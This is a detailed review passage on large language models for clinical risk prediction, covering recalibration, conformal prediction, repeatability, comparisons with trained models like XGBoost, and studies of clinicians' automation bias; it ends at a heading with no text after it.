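Suppose a hospital gives a preventive drug to anyone whose risk is at least 10%. Suppose also that two models, A and B, rank its patients identically, but B assigns a 30% risk to patients whose true risk is 5%.

| Group | Patients | True risk | Model A states | Model B states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 800 | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Higher risk | 200 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

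Both models have an AUROC of 0.77. With model A, the hospital treats 200 patients, 80 of whom would otherwise have the outcome. With model B it treats all 1,000. The extra 800 include 40 who would have the outcome and 760 who would not, or 19 needless treatments for each useful one. A threshold of 10% means accepting at most nine. (By the net benefit formula, A scores 0.067 and B scores 0.022.)

The hospital could get the same decisions from model B by treating only patients above 50%, but it would first have to know how far off the model's probabilities were. Real models need similar adjustments. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, the thresholds that worked best for predicting death after bleeding in the brain were between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language models and well below 0.5 for XGBoost.

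### Recalibration needs local outcomes

Recalibration fits a curve that converts the model's probabilities into observed rates. A simple version is

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For model B, recalibrating with a = −1.98 and b = 1.14 changes a predicted risk of 30% to 5% and one of 80% to 40%. A prediction of 50% would become 12%. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of patients as long as b is positive, and it can't separate patients who had the same predicted risk.

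A fitted curve also can't make a weak model informative. Qwen3-8B ranked Zhan and colleagues' cancer patients well from their notes alone, so fitting a curve to its inflated probabilities should recover much of their value. On Brown and colleagues' intensive-care task, a curve could greatly improve GPT-4's Brier score of 0.152, but its AUROC was about 0.61, so the new probabilities would be little better than giving everyone the average risk.

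Bigan and Dufour (2026), who both work at a company called TinyPred, tested recalibration with very little data in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*. They gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B between 10 and 50 labelled patients as examples for three tasks, including predicting death from sepsis. The models' raw word probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, with very poor Brier scores. Recalibrating them by fitting a curve on the same few patients brought the scores to about the level of the best conventional models, which the team had not recalibrated.

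The results depended on the type of curve used for calibration. Platt calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve, squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range. On two of the three tasks, this made them less useful for decisions than the raw probabilities, even though the Brier score improved. Isotonic calibration fits a series of steps that never go down, so some patients with different raw probabilities end up with the same calibrated one. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible smooth curve, worked best overall.

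The average beta curve was reasonable, but the curves varied a lot between sets of labelled patients. A hospital would have only one set, and a set of ten sepsis patients may include just one death.

The main drawback of recalibration is that it requires labelled local records for each outcome, and a hospital chooses an untrained language model partly because it lacks them. Recalibrating with a simple curve takes fewer records than training a full conventional model, because the curve has only two numbers to fit, but 100 patients may still be too few. If five of 100 local patients with a stated risk of 30% have the outcome, the 95% interval for their true risk runs from about 2% to 11%, which still includes the treatment threshold. With 50 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 4% to 7%, but a hospital with 1,000 labelled patients could also train a logistic regression.

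### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of correcting the probability, it gives each patient a set of possible outcomes and controls how often the set leaves out the true one. *SAFER* (2025) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. Take n labelled patients whom the developers did not use to train the model. This is the calibration set.
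3. Score each of them as s = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the true outcome). A high score means that the model was confidently wrong.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
5. For a new patient, include every outcome whose own score, 1 − p, is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.85, so an outcome needs a probability of at least 15% to enter the set. If the model gives our patient a 92% chance of needing intensive care, her set contains only "intensive care". If it gives her a 70% chance, the set contains both outcomes, so the doctor can't use it to rule out either.

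The set is guaranteed to include the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, because a useless model produces sets with both outcomes. But the 90% is an average over all patients, and the rate can be much lower for patients who die, for patients over 80, or for those whose sets contain only one outcome.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can lead to poor coverage. With 99 calibration patients, the real long-run coverage will usually be somewhere between 83% and 95%, and the hospital won't know where in that range it falls.

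*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains that conformal prediction relies on one assumption, exchangeability. This means that changing the order of the calibration patients and the new patient would not change the joint probability of their data. A winter flu wave or a calibration set with an artificial mix of outcomes can break this assumption.

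### GPT-4o and early death in intensive care

*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, using MIMIC-III patients with acute kidney failure admitted through the emergency department. Of 4,714 admissions, 910 (19.3%) ended in death. The team dropped most of the survivors to get equal numbers of deaths and survivals, which left 1,354 records, half for calibration and half for testing.

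GPT-4o read the notes from the first 24 hours in intensive care and answered "Yes" or "No", without retrieval or solved examples. The team combined counting with word probabilities by running each prompt 30 times, recording the probabilities of the ten most likely words each time, and adding up those for "yes" and "no".

Before conformal prediction, GPT-4o identified 93% of the patients who died but only 13% of those who survived. The prompt may partly explain this, because it called for a "Yes" if the note suggested that the patient was at risk of dying in hospital, and a doctor could reasonably say that of almost anyone in intensive care with kidney failure. Note length may also have contributed. The notes of survivors whom GPT-4o wrongly flagged were about twice as long as those of survivors it correctly identified, and the notes of patients whose deaths it missed were unusually short.

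| Conformal result, 90% target | Deaths | Survivors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set includes the true outcome | 99.7% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| Set has only one outcome | 45.8% | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Set has both outcomes | 54.2% | 79.9% | 67.1% |

The method met its 90% target, but two thirds of the prediction sets contained both outcomes and so gave a doctor no prediction. Overall, about 29% of the single-outcome sets were wrong. No set was empty, so the 18.9% of survivors whose set missed the true outcome must have had a set containing only death. Only 20.1% of survivors had a single-outcome set, so nearly all of those sets were wrong.

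In ordinary use the results would be worse, because most patients survive. At the real death rate of 19.3%, coverage would be

0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1% = 84.7%,

which is below the target. Of every 1,000 patients, about 240 would get a set containing only death, and roughly 150 of them would survive. The guarantee hasn't failed here. It never applied to these patients, because the calibration set had an artificial death rate.

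Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest calculating a separate cutoff for each outcome, aiming for 90% coverage among deaths and 90% among survivors. A change in the death rate alone would not invalidate that coverage. But the method needs enough labelled patients with each outcome, and covering more survivors would mean including both outcomes in even more of their prediction sets.

### Three runs on the same patients

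A model's estimate for the same patient can change from run to run, although conformal prediction and recalibration both treat it as fixed. Jang and colleagues show two of ten replies that gpt-oss-120b gave about one intensive-care patient. One listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, and the other listed only signs of improvement and predicted survival. A doctor who saw only one of these replies would not know that the model had also predicted the opposite outcome.

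Li (2026) measured repeatability in *Performance of a Large Language Model for Predicting Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes*, a study of patients with knee osteoarthritis. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a rheumatologist read the same interview records and imaging reports. Each then predicted the patients' condition six months later on two scales: WOMAC, a questionnaire score for pain, stiffness and daily function, and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which rates joint damage on an X-ray. The model ran three times, and 111 patients completed the follow-up.

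| Predictor | Average error in WOMAC score | Correct X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three runs | 5.92 to 6.58 | 66.7% to 68.5% |
| Rheumatologist | 3.86 | 86.5% |
| Assuming no change | 5.43 | – |

The model's predictions were no better than assuming that every patient would stay the same. Its repeatability looked excellent when measured by intraclass correlation (0.982 and 0.965 between runs, where 1 is perfect), but the runs agreed exactly for only 35 patients (31.5%) in one comparison and seven (6.3%) in the other.

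Both results can hold because an intraclass correlation compares the variation between runs with the variation between patients:

ICC = V_patients / (V_patients + V_runs).

Suppose patients' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and scores from repeated runs on one patient have a standard deviation of 2. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 225 / (225 + 4), or 0.98, so the runs agree on which patients are badly affected and which are not. Yet three runs on the same patient would give the same whole-number score only about 2% of the time.

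Exact agreement is a strict test for a long scale, since a one-point difference on a questionnaire rarely matters. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is easily high when patients differ widely, and it does not measure accuracy. A program that copied each patient's current score into the forecast would have a perfect ICC. For risk prediction, it is more useful to report the share of patients whose estimates cross the treatment threshold between runs. If the threshold for a drug is 10%, for example, a patient with estimates of 9%, 11% and 12% would get it in two runs out of three.

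### Wording, passage order and model updates

In Zhan and colleagues' study, rewording the question nearly halved the share of patients predicted to die. Jang and colleagues made a smaller change, adding one sentence that told the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death, and then counted ten replies per patient. For gpt-oss-120b, the new wording slightly reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates, from 24 to 21 percentage points, but did not improve the ranking of patients by risk (AUROC went from 0.760 to 0.755).

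Some changes to a prompt don't affect the AUROC, which stayed the same when Bigan and Dufour removed the units from the patients' measurements. The choice of labelled examples also affected the AUROC much less for the language models than for the conventional models, although the recalibrated probabilities still varied.

The order of the retrieved passages may also affect the risk estimate. A small change to the query or the database can make a search return the same passages in a different order. Jang and colleagues guarded against a related problem by training TRIAGE with its two arguments in both orders, so that it would not link an outcome with a position. But there seems to be no published test of how shuffling the retrieved passages changes the estimates of a clinical risk prediction system. Researchers could easily run one by shuffling the same passages several times and comparing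 the spread of estimates with the spread from repeated runs in the original order.

Model updates are harder to test because the old version may be gone. When Jang and colleagues extended an earlier method to new datasets, they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to write the method's descriptions of clinical variables because the ChatGPT version used in the original work was no longer available. A vendor may also change the model behind a product name without telling customers.

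A model update can invalidate a recalibration curve or a conformal cutoff even if the new model is better. If an update doubles the odds for every patient, a risk of 6% becomes 11%, which crosses the hospital's 10% threshold, but the AUROC doesn't change. Bigan and Dufour used a dated version of GPT-4o, which at least keeps the model fixed for as long as the vendor offers it. A hospital could do the same, and keep a few hundred past cases with known outcomes to rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the search software changes.

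## When does a conventional model still predict better?

A hospital that keeps a few hundred past cases for checking a language model could also train a conventional model on them. Which model would predict better depends on the number of labelled patients, whether the useful information is in numbers or free text, and whether the outcome depends mainly on how ill the patient is or on how the hospital works.

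### The ClinicRealm benchmark

The broadest comparison, *ClinicRealm* (April 2026), tests 15 GPT-style language models, including GPT-5 and several DeepSeek models, against 11 conventional methods, from decision trees to neural networks designed for hospital records. It also includes five BERT-style models, which are older, smaller language models trained to classify text rather than write it.

Each of its MIMIC tests had 200 patients, of whom 17 to 20 died in hospital. In MIMIC-IV, 53 counted as readmitted within 30 days, a label that includes patients who died in that time. The trained models learned from 8,750 other patients. Another dataset covers 485 COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China. The table gives AUROCs for MIMIC, some from the fuller tables in the *ClinicRealm* preprint.

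| Prediction and data | Leading prompted model | Leading trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Death, notes from the first 24 hours | 0.908 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.880 (GatorTron) |
| Death, discharge summary | 0.979 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 0.915 (GatorTron) |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 0.876 (o3-mini-high) | 0.778 (HuatuoGPT-o1) |
| Death, structured data | 0.860 (GPT-4o) | 0.943 (AdaCare) |
| Readmission, structured data | 0.739 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.825 (LSTM) |

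Prompted language models performed best on notes, and trained neural networks performed best on structured data. In the second and fourth rows, the models were given data from the whole stay, so those results aren't forecasts.

The prompted models' lead on notes is less decisive than it looks. The first row is a real forecast, but its AUROC of nearly 0.9 was measured on 20 deaths, so the margin of error is about ±0.09, which is larger than the 0.03 gap. The team also cut the trained models' input to 512 tokens but allowed the prompted models 8,192. The discharge summaries in Zhan and colleagues' study were typically several times longer than 512 tokens, so GatorTron may have seen only the start of most of them. A fair test would include a trained classifier that reads the whole note, even one that only counts words. At the Taiwanese hospital that tested textbook retrieval, XGBoost did better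 than the language models when it had the same text.

Still, the prompted models got these scores without any labelled notes. A hospital with few labels and good notes has reason to try a prompted model.

### Structured data and small samples

To imitate a hospital with hardly any data, *ClinicRealm* retrained the conventional models on ten patients, five with the outcome and five without. In predicting death in MIMIC-IV, ten of these 11 models scored between 0.56 and 0.75, and the other, AdaCare, scored 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.86. The test set had only 17 deaths, so GPT-4o's lead over AdaCare could be due to chance, but its lead over most of the others is too large for that. GPT-4o's prompt contained example patients, although *ClinicRealm* calls the result zero-shot. Without the examples, GPT-4o scored 0.76. EHR-RAG also usually beat logistic regression when the regression was trained on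 16 or fewer cases per class.

At Tongji Hospital, CatBoost trained on only ten patients scored 0.994 for predicting death, compared with 0.968 for GPT-4o. Laboratory results from the whole stay probably made the outcome obvious.

GPT-4o's large lead over the tree-based models in the benchmark is not evidence that it beats a well-built conventional model. XGBoost, trained on all 8,750 patients, scored only 0.65 for predicting death in MIMIC-IV, and CatBoost scored 0.71. Other teams get between 0.87 and 0.95 from similar models on the same database, so something in the way this benchmark passed data to the tree models probably lowered their scores.

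GPT-5 did worse with discharge summaries and structured data together than with the summaries alone. For death, it scored 0.976 from summaries, 0.813 from structured data and 0.920 from both. For readmission, the scores were 0.863, 0.657 and 0.738. A trained network that merged the two sources predicted death slightly better than using structured data alone did (0.956 against 0.943), but it did not predict readmission any better.

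*ClinicRealm* describes no arm that used retrieval, so it shows how well prompted models compete but not whether retrieval would help them. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) does include retrieval. Its best AUROC for death in MIMIC-IV was 0.763, from a single large model that reasoned step by step without retrieval. Systems of several cooperating models scored 0.741 and 0.693 with similar patients in the prompt, and 0.730 and 0.677 with retrieved text added. Readmission predictions were close to chance with every method.

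### What the clinicians found in the reasoning

Five clinicians reviewed explanations from the best language model in each of four settings and scored them from 1 to 5. The average score for accuracy and safety was 4.30 for predicting death from discharge summaries, 3.41 and 3.60 for the two predictions from structured data, and 2.80 for predicting readmission from summaries. The model in that last setting had an AUROC of 0.876, so a model can rank patients well and still give reasons that clinicians distrust. The reviewers saw the true outcome alongside each explanation, which probably made them harsher on wrong predictions.

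The error analysis covers 100 cases:

| Prediction | Cases | With a factual error | With flawed logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high risk | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, low risk | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| False alarm | 60 | 17 | 0 |
| Missed outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*ClinicRealm* concludes that false alarms come mainly from wrong or invented facts and missed outcomes from flawed reasoning. The evidence for both claims is weak. Reviewers noticed no factual error in 43 of the 60 false alarms, and the claim about missed outcomes rests on one patient.

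The models flagged 60 of the 84 patients without the outcome, a specificity of 29%, and only one flag in five was correct. The cases were a random sample of the test patients, so a hospital using the same cutoff would probably have seen similar rates. The models ranked patients well by risk, but they called far too many high-risk, as GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B did in earlier studies.

*ClinicRealm* reports that prompted language models were generally fairer than conventional ones across age, sex and race, and that conventional models trained on the full data sometimes amplified differences by age and sex. The fairness measures compare flag rates and recall between groups, so, as at Vanderbilt, a model can score well by flagging patients indiscriminately. The test set also had 17 deaths, so each group's recall for mortality is based on few patients.

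### What local training adds

A logistic regression estimates its intercept, which sets the average risk, and the weight of each feature from thousands of local patients. A prompted model relies on general medical knowledge and perhaps a few example patients, which are far too few to estimate dozens of weights. Recalibration can correct a wrong average risk, but it can't correct a ranking of patients that is wrong because the model gives features the wrong weight for the local population.

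In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) first prompted the language model Mistral-7B with MIMIC-IV records written out as text. They then trained the same model to continue such records, and finally trained it on labelled outcomes.

| Version | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission to hospital |
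|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| XGBoost | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on codes | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on text | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |

Local training raised the same model's performance from near chance to better than XGBoost. In the third row, the team replaced the descriptions of diagnoses and drugs with arbitrary codes, so the model could no longer use what it had learned about those words, and its scores fell on all four tasks. General medical knowledge therefore helps prediction, but this model needed local cases before it could use that knowledge. Mistral-7B is small and old, and a prompted GPT-5 would surely score higher than the first row.

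GPT-4o, a stronger model, showed the same limit on the Tongji data. It predicted almost perfectly which COVID-19 patients died, but its predictions of how much longer patients would stay were off by an average of 14.6 days, in a group whose stays averaged about seven days. The best conventional model trained on ten patients was off by 3.2 days. Length of stay early in the pandemic presumably depended on the hospital's own discharge rules, which GPT-4o could not learn from the measurements.

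### How many labelled patients are enough?

In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how many labelled patients a conventional model needs to match MedJev, an open model with nine billion parameters that returns a probability without writing a reply. They trained XGBoost and a word-frequency logistic regression on between 25 and 1,000 labelled patients each, then compared both with MedJev. The last column shows roughly how many labelled patients it took for the first of the two to match MedJev.

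| Prediction | Qwen3.5-9B | MedJev | XGBoost | Labels to match MedJev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.902 | More than 1,000 |
| Readmission | 0.650 | 0.671 | 0.684 | 1,000 |
| Stay over 7 days | 0.664 | 0.688 | 0.719 | 200 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.809 | 200 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.824 | 100 |

Death depends mostly on the patient's condition, and the language model MedJev predicted it about as well as a conventional model did. Emergency admission also depends on available beds and local practice, and a conventional model trained on only 100 or 200 patients predicted it better than MedJev did.

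MedJev's score for predicting death may be inflated. Lee and colleagues adapted the model on MIMIC-IV notes and tested it on MIMIC-IV patients, so the training notes may have included how some test patients' stays ended. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model from which MedJev was adapted, is the safer comparison, and it matched XGBoost. But a random sample of 1,000 admissions would give XGBoost only about 22 deaths to train on.

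The conventional model predicts better when it is trained on far more data. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained LightGBM, another tree-based model, on patients from a pool of about 90,000. It scored 0.953 for death in hospital, 0.862 for a long stay and 0.776 for readmission. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted with the same records as text, scored 0.827, 0.639 and 0.527, and its scores fell on all three when it was asked to reason first. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting new diseases over two years. The prompted medical model MedGemma-27B scored below a fine-tuned record model for five of six diseases, including heart failure (0.736 against 0.862).

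A trained model loses part of its advantage over a prompted language model when it is used on another hospital's data. Shin and Kim tested their own system, a language model trained on Boston records, on Stanford's EHRSHOT data without retraining it. Its average AUROC over the three tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.78. A small hospital that borrows a model from a large one can't assume the model will still predict better than a prompted language model.

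Some hospitals and researchers will never have enough labels. Bigan and Dufour mention rare diseases and mid-stage drug trials, which typically enrol fewer than 50 patients. A language model is also convenient when the questions keep changing. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) tested GPT-5 on 500 questions about intensive-care patients, such as whether they would need dialysis or a transfusion later in the stay. It scored 0.795 overall, and a conventional approach would have needed labels for each kind of event. They did not include a conventional model, so it is unknown whether one would have predicted better, or by how much.

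### Dividing the work

A hospital doesn't have to choose one or the other. The main arrangements differ in which model produces the final number.

| Arrangement | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model gives the number, language model explains it | The hospital can validate and recalibrate the number in the usual way | The explanation may not match what drove the number |
| Language model revises the trained model's number | It can use details in the notes that the trained model never saw | It may copy the number or make it worse, and its answer can vary between runs |
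| Language model reads the notes, trained model gives the number | Past outcomes determine how much weight the text gets | It needs labelled patients with notes |
| Language model works alone | It needs no labels to start | Somebody still has to check its probabilities locally |

Mount Sinai used the second arrangement and found no measurable gain over its conventional ensemble. KAMELEON used the third and gained a lot, probably because its classifier had no other access to the notes. Shin and Kim's results fit that explanation. They wrote each record out as text, which only repeated the codes that LightGBM already had. Adding an embedding of that text, plus one from a trained record model, lowered LightGBM's average AUROC slightly, from 0.864 to 0.855.

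For the first arrangement, a language model needs information about what drove the trained model's estimate. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) describes one way to supply this for predictions of acute kidney injury. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, identifies the five features that contributed most to XGBoost's prediction, and the prompt lists them with their direction and importance. In that study the language model then made its own prediction, but the same list could also be used to explain XGBoost's prediction.

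### The lymph node study

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second arrangement on 767 lung cancer patients at one hospital in Beijing. The task was to predict before surgery whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes in the chest, which affects whether a patient should have drug treatment first. The cancer had spread to these nodes in 104 patients (13.6%).

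The team trained four models, including logistic regression and a random forest, on 26 clinical features. They gave the language model the patient's data and the probability predicted by one of these models. They instructed it to estimate the risk from the patient's data, then revise the estimate using the probability and the overall rate of spread. It answered five times, and the team combined the answers.

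| Predictor | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.756 | 0.349 |
| Logistic regression | 0.759 | 0.387 |
| Four trained models combined | 0.767 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.4 with logistic regression | 0.777 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with random forest | 0.781 | 0.415 |

The hybrids did best, but they beat the combination of trained models by only 0.010 to 0.014. Yu and colleagues tried 48 hybrids (three language models, four trained models and four ways of combining the answers), and the best of 48 will look good partly by luck. They advise caution about their p-values for this reason. Most of the hybrids improved on the trained model they started from, which is better evidence for hybrids than the top score.

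The language model's judgement may not have produced the gain. Averaging two imperfect estimates is often more accurate than using either one alone, and the study includes no simple average of GPT-5.4's own estimate and the logistic regression's for comparison. The language model also had the free-text history and scan report, while the trained models had only the features the team extracted from them.

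One clinician rated 100 of the written explanations for coherence, factual accuracy and invented content, giving 91 the top score of 5 and the other nine a 4. Ratings this uniform can't help a doctor tell good risk estimates from bad ones, and with an AUROC of 0.78, many of the estimates are bad. *ClinicRealm*'s five reviewers were much less generous, although they judged different models and tasks.

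### How far has the gap moved since GPT-4?

The table sets the GPT-4 studies beside the newer comparisons. All figures are AUROCs.

| Prompted model | Prediction | Prompted | Locally trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Intensive care within 24 hours (Vanderbilt) | 0.602 | 0.894 |
| GPT-4 | Emergency admission (Mount Sinai) | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | Death, structured data (*ClinicRealm*) | 0.813 | 0.943 |
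| GPT-5.1 | Death in hospital (Jang and colleagues) | 0.839 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Emergency admission (Lee and colleagues) | 0.756 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | Lymph node spread (Yu and colleagues) | 0.756 | 0.759 |

The gap seems to shrink from 0.29 to almost nothing, but the tasks changed along with the models. Two studies predicted emergency admission, with a gap of 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.05 for a small open model from 2026. However, Mount Sinai could train its ensemble on hundreds of thousands of visits, while Lee and colleagues gave XGBoost at most 1,000. In the lymph node study, where the gap almost disappears, the logistic regression learned from about 690 patients. The amount of training data could explain as much of the trend as better language models do. Measuring progress properly would require running a current model on Vanderbilt's two tasks, and nobody seems to have published that.

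GPT-5.4, in a version dated March 2026, appears to be the newest general model that researchers have compared with trained baselines on a clinical prediction. Most newer tests on hospital records cover other tasks. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 systems, some of them built on frontier models, on 750 audits of past care, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems reached the right verdict in 65% to 76% of cases, but auditing past care is a different task from predicting what will happen to a patient. The lack of risk prediction results for the newest models limits what we can conclude about them, but it is no reason to expect them to do badly.

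## Does clinician review catch the errors?

Nearly every study recommends that a clinician check the model's risk estimate, but few test whether this works. "Review" can also mean several things. In a study, clinicians may grade a batch of outputs for quality. In a hospital, a doctor or nurse may have to accept or reject each prediction before anyone acts on it. Someone may also audit a sample of past predictions once the outcomes are known.

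Good ratings for a model's reports don't show that a busy doctor would catch an error in them. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists rated reports in which a language model explained a heart-rhythm classifier's results, and 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust. Finding errors wasn't part of the survey, and the cardiologists could have given the same rating to a report that increased their trust in wrong results.

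### What a reviewer would have to do

| Error | Work needed to catch it | Visible in one patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misquoted fact | Open the cited entry and compare | Yes |
| Outdated value | Check the date and look for a newer result | Yes |
| Omitted fact | Read the parts of the record that the search did not return | Yes, but slowly |
| Stated reason that did not drive the estimate | Change that fact and rerun the prediction | Not by reading |
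| Wrong probability | Compare predictions with outcomes in many patients | No |

A reviewer may need only a minute to check a cited entry, but looking for omissions can take far longer than any reviewer has. Myers and colleagues mention charts of 200,000 words, and reading one at 240 words a minute would take about 14 hours.

A doctor might reject an absurd estimate, such as 2% for a patient in shock, but reading won't reveal less obvious errors. Suppose the model gives our emergency patient a 30% risk of intensive care when her true risk is 5%, and she stays on the ward. She had a 70% chance of staying there if the model was right and a 95% chance if her true risk was 5%, so her outcome is only weak evidence that the model was wrong. Only an audit of many patients can show that those given a 30% risk usually have a true risk of about 5%.

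### Grading advice built on a risk estimate

Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, tested using a language model to turn a trained model's risk estimates into advice. The Taiwan-based team used data from MIMIC-IV. XGBoost estimated each patient's risk of dying in intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.829, and SHAP calculated how much each feature contributed to the estimate. GPT-4o then interpreted the risk factors, recommended tests and treatment, and wrote a follow-up plan and a summary.

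The researchers varied the prompt and the information in it, producing 1,080 responses about 120 admissions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, scored each response out of 100, using 25 items worth up to 4 points each.

| Prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With risk and feature contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
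| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

The risk and feature contributions together added between 1.2 and 5.3 points. Replacing the simple prompt with a five-turn conversation added about 20.

Yeh and colleagues checked Claude's scoring against that of six clinicians, including intensive-care doctors, residents and nurses, on 90 other responses. The intraclass correlation was 0.979, but a high correlation is easy to reach here because the responses came from the same three prompts, whose scores differ widely. It is therefore weak evidence that Claude can judge a one-point difference, which is roughly how much the added information improved scores with two of the prompts.

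No clinician used the advice to make a decision. A clear, thorough report could score well even if XGBoost had badly misjudged the patient's risk. The team calls this a feasibility study and wants later studies to measure clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite contradictory information, affects real care as well as experiments. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, from heart tracings. In 10% of cases, patients got unnecessary drugs as a result.

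The most direct test with a language model concerned diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

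Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors didn't lower scores in those cases, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because everyone had access to some version of the advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

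Experience helps clinicians catch some errors, at least in reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
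|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that an explainable model's errors are most likely to mislead people with the least medical knowledge.

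### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

The trial most similar to the systems in this reference tested physicians on dermatology questions with the help of a retrieval-based assistant. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built the assistant, called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook and links its answers to the passages it used. In the trial, CORA used Llama-4 Scout to write the answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

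Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The wrong advice consisted of CORA's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers. The table covers decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Did any citation seem to support CORA? | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
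|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians resisted wrong advice well when its citations looked irrelevant, but poorly when they looked relevant. Similarity search tends to return passages that cover the right disease and drug but don't establish the answer.

These figures don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, with or without a citation. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without citations and that the figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

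Some doctors do much better than the advice they get. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect advice on six difficult treatment decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have led them to it only 31.8% of the time. These physicians were specialists working in their own field, which may explain why they resisted bad advice better than the physicians in Pakistan.

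### Two trials closer to risk prediction

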